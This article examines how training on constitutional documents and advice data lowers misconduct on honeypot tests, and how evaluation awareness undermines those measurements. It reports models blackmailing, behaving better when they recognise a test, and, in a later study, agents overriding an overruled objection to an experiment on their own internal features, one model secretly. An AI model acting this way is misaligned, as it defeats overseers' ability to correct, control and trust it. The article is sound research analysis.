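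When the team repeated the training without revising the users' messages, misconduct rose to only 2%, a change within the margin of error. When they left the answers unrevised, it rose to 19%, just below the original 22%. On these honeypots, at least, removing repetitive wording from the prompts reduced misconduct far less than improving the answers did.

The same figures complicate the claim that training data unlike the test works better. With extra instructions but no final rewriting, honeypot data gave a rate of 3% and advice data 19%. The honeypot set was about ten times larger, but its resemblance to the test may also have helped. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe a honeypot dataset whose answers were rewritten with the constitution in the same way, so the advice data's efficiency could come from better answers, the change of situation, or both.

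All this evidence comes from one company, which built the models, wrote the constitution, generated the data and designed the assessment. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results, and that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods behave as models get larger. Results from the released models are even harder to interpret than the experiments. From Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic changed the documents, the supervised examples and the reinforcement learning together, so it is unclear which change produced the good scores.

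### Documents and stories that resemble no test

Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic documents instead of scenarios and responses. They had models write documents that look like pretraining text, trained a base model to continue them, and then used a small set of ordinary chat transcripts to turn that model into an assistant. Some documents were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well.

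Although the stories were not about blackmail or similar honeypots, training on 14 million tokens of them significantly lowered misconduct compared with chat training alone. A larger mixture of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate series that varied the amount of data, the rate kept falling up to 350 million tokens. These rates start higher than those for Claude Sonnet 4 because they cover only blackmail and come from base models with only a little chat training. The final rate of 19% is therefore not comparable with the 1% from the advice data.

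Another 12,000 stories, about 30 million tokens, portrayed characters who set healthy boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. The basic comparison also omits the document training instead of replacing it with unrelated text, so it can't separate the effect of the stories from that of more training.

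A model might memorise such documents without acting on them. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave answers to open questions that agreed more closely with it and blackmailed less often, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

Other results suggest that a model can know the character described in the documents without fully adopting it. One model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted after fine-tuning on answers that followed the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues still found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

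The improvements survived further training. The team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained better aligned throughout. Other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training on tasks that reward cheating, could have a different effect, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent that effect.

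### Recognising a test

A low rate of misconduct on honeypots is good news only if the model would behave the same way outside them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of honeypots as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. The measured rate is

> 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 30% = 3%

In real use, where nothing marks the situation as a test, the rate could be as high as 30%. In that case, the model recognizes tests by a learned cue similar to word overlap, except that the cue is the artificial look of the whole scenario. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness.

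Fortune (2025) reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, especially when the scenarios were strange. Unspoken recognition could be more common. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research pointed out that if a model mentions the test in 20% of runs, nobody knows how far to trust the other 80%.

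Anthropic looked for internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests and found activity patterns that responded to emails from a blackmail scenario. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Recognition therefore seems to explain only some of its good scores. According to the summary of Hobbhahn's talk, covert harmful behaviour likewise rose when researchers removed evaluation awareness and fell when they added it.

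Suppressing a model's recognition of tests is an imperfect check, however. Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in a comment quoted in *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, that a model that doesn't notice a test is not in the same state as one that is confident it is in real use. Only the second state shows what the model would do when it believes its actions have consequences.

Critics on AI safety forums have argued that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested came from its training on synthetic honeypots. This is plausible because the scenarios shared an artificial structure and the right response was always to decline the bait. Learning to recognise that structure would help a model predict the response. One participant suggested that Anthropic had broadened the moral content of its training without varying the settings enough, so the model used good judgement only in scenes that looked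 like training or tests. On this view, the remedy is more varied data, since leaving important situations out of training is also risky. Others were less sure this would work, because any situation unusual enough to test generalisation may also look fake.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic never trained the model on prompts resembling honeypots. It also removed other data that it thought might make the model more aware of being tested, but this had only a modest effect, and Opus 4.5 still spoke of being tested. Anthropic could not fully determine why, but suspected that training the model to reason more carefully about the motives behind users' prompts was part of the cause. Training meant to improve judgement may therefore also make a model better at spotting tests.

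This weakens the forum argument but does not refute it. Honeypot training is evidently not necessary for evaluation awareness, but it may still have increased it in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. It also reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

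Evaluation awareness also complicates the results from *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5 was its first model to get a perfect score on the blackmail test. But when it released the model, it chose not to publish full results on an expanded set of such scenarios. The model's output had often identified the scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real extreme situations. The fall from 22% to 1% in the experimental versions of Sonnet 4 would be more convincing with a measure of how often each version recognised the honeypots.

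The held-out assessment gives some protection against narrow training, but less against the model recognising simulated situations, because the assessment also consists of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a broader criticism of such assessments in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. If a model were misaligned at the end of its training, assessments of it would also become less reliable. Good scores are weaker evidence when the model can influence the test than when the measurement is independent.

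### New scenarios for later models

No one can list every situation an agent may meet, so researchers keep inventing new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models act as research agents at a fictional AI company. The team there planned to remove the internal features a model uses to represent its own states. The agent had objected on welfare grounds, and the project leader had heard and overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the agent still interfered with the experiment.

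| Model | Interfered and told the team | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests, but it overrode an explicit decision in 40% of these runs, so a perfect score on one kind of honeypot did not guarantee that an agent would stay within its authority in another. None of the Claude models hid what they had done, which makes their overrides much less serious than secretly altering an experiment. They mentioned a possible test in at most two of 20 runs, so spoken awareness of being tested, at least, does not explain their openness.

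The rates are a poor basis for ranking models because Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might fail in a version adapted to it. The study also doesn't show why the Claude models interfered. They may have lacked training for this situation, in which case more examples of good conduct might correct the problem. Or they may have too readily applied the ethical reasoning they had learned, treating a sincere objection as permission to act on it. In that case, the training data would also need examples in which the right response is to object openly and then accept the decision.
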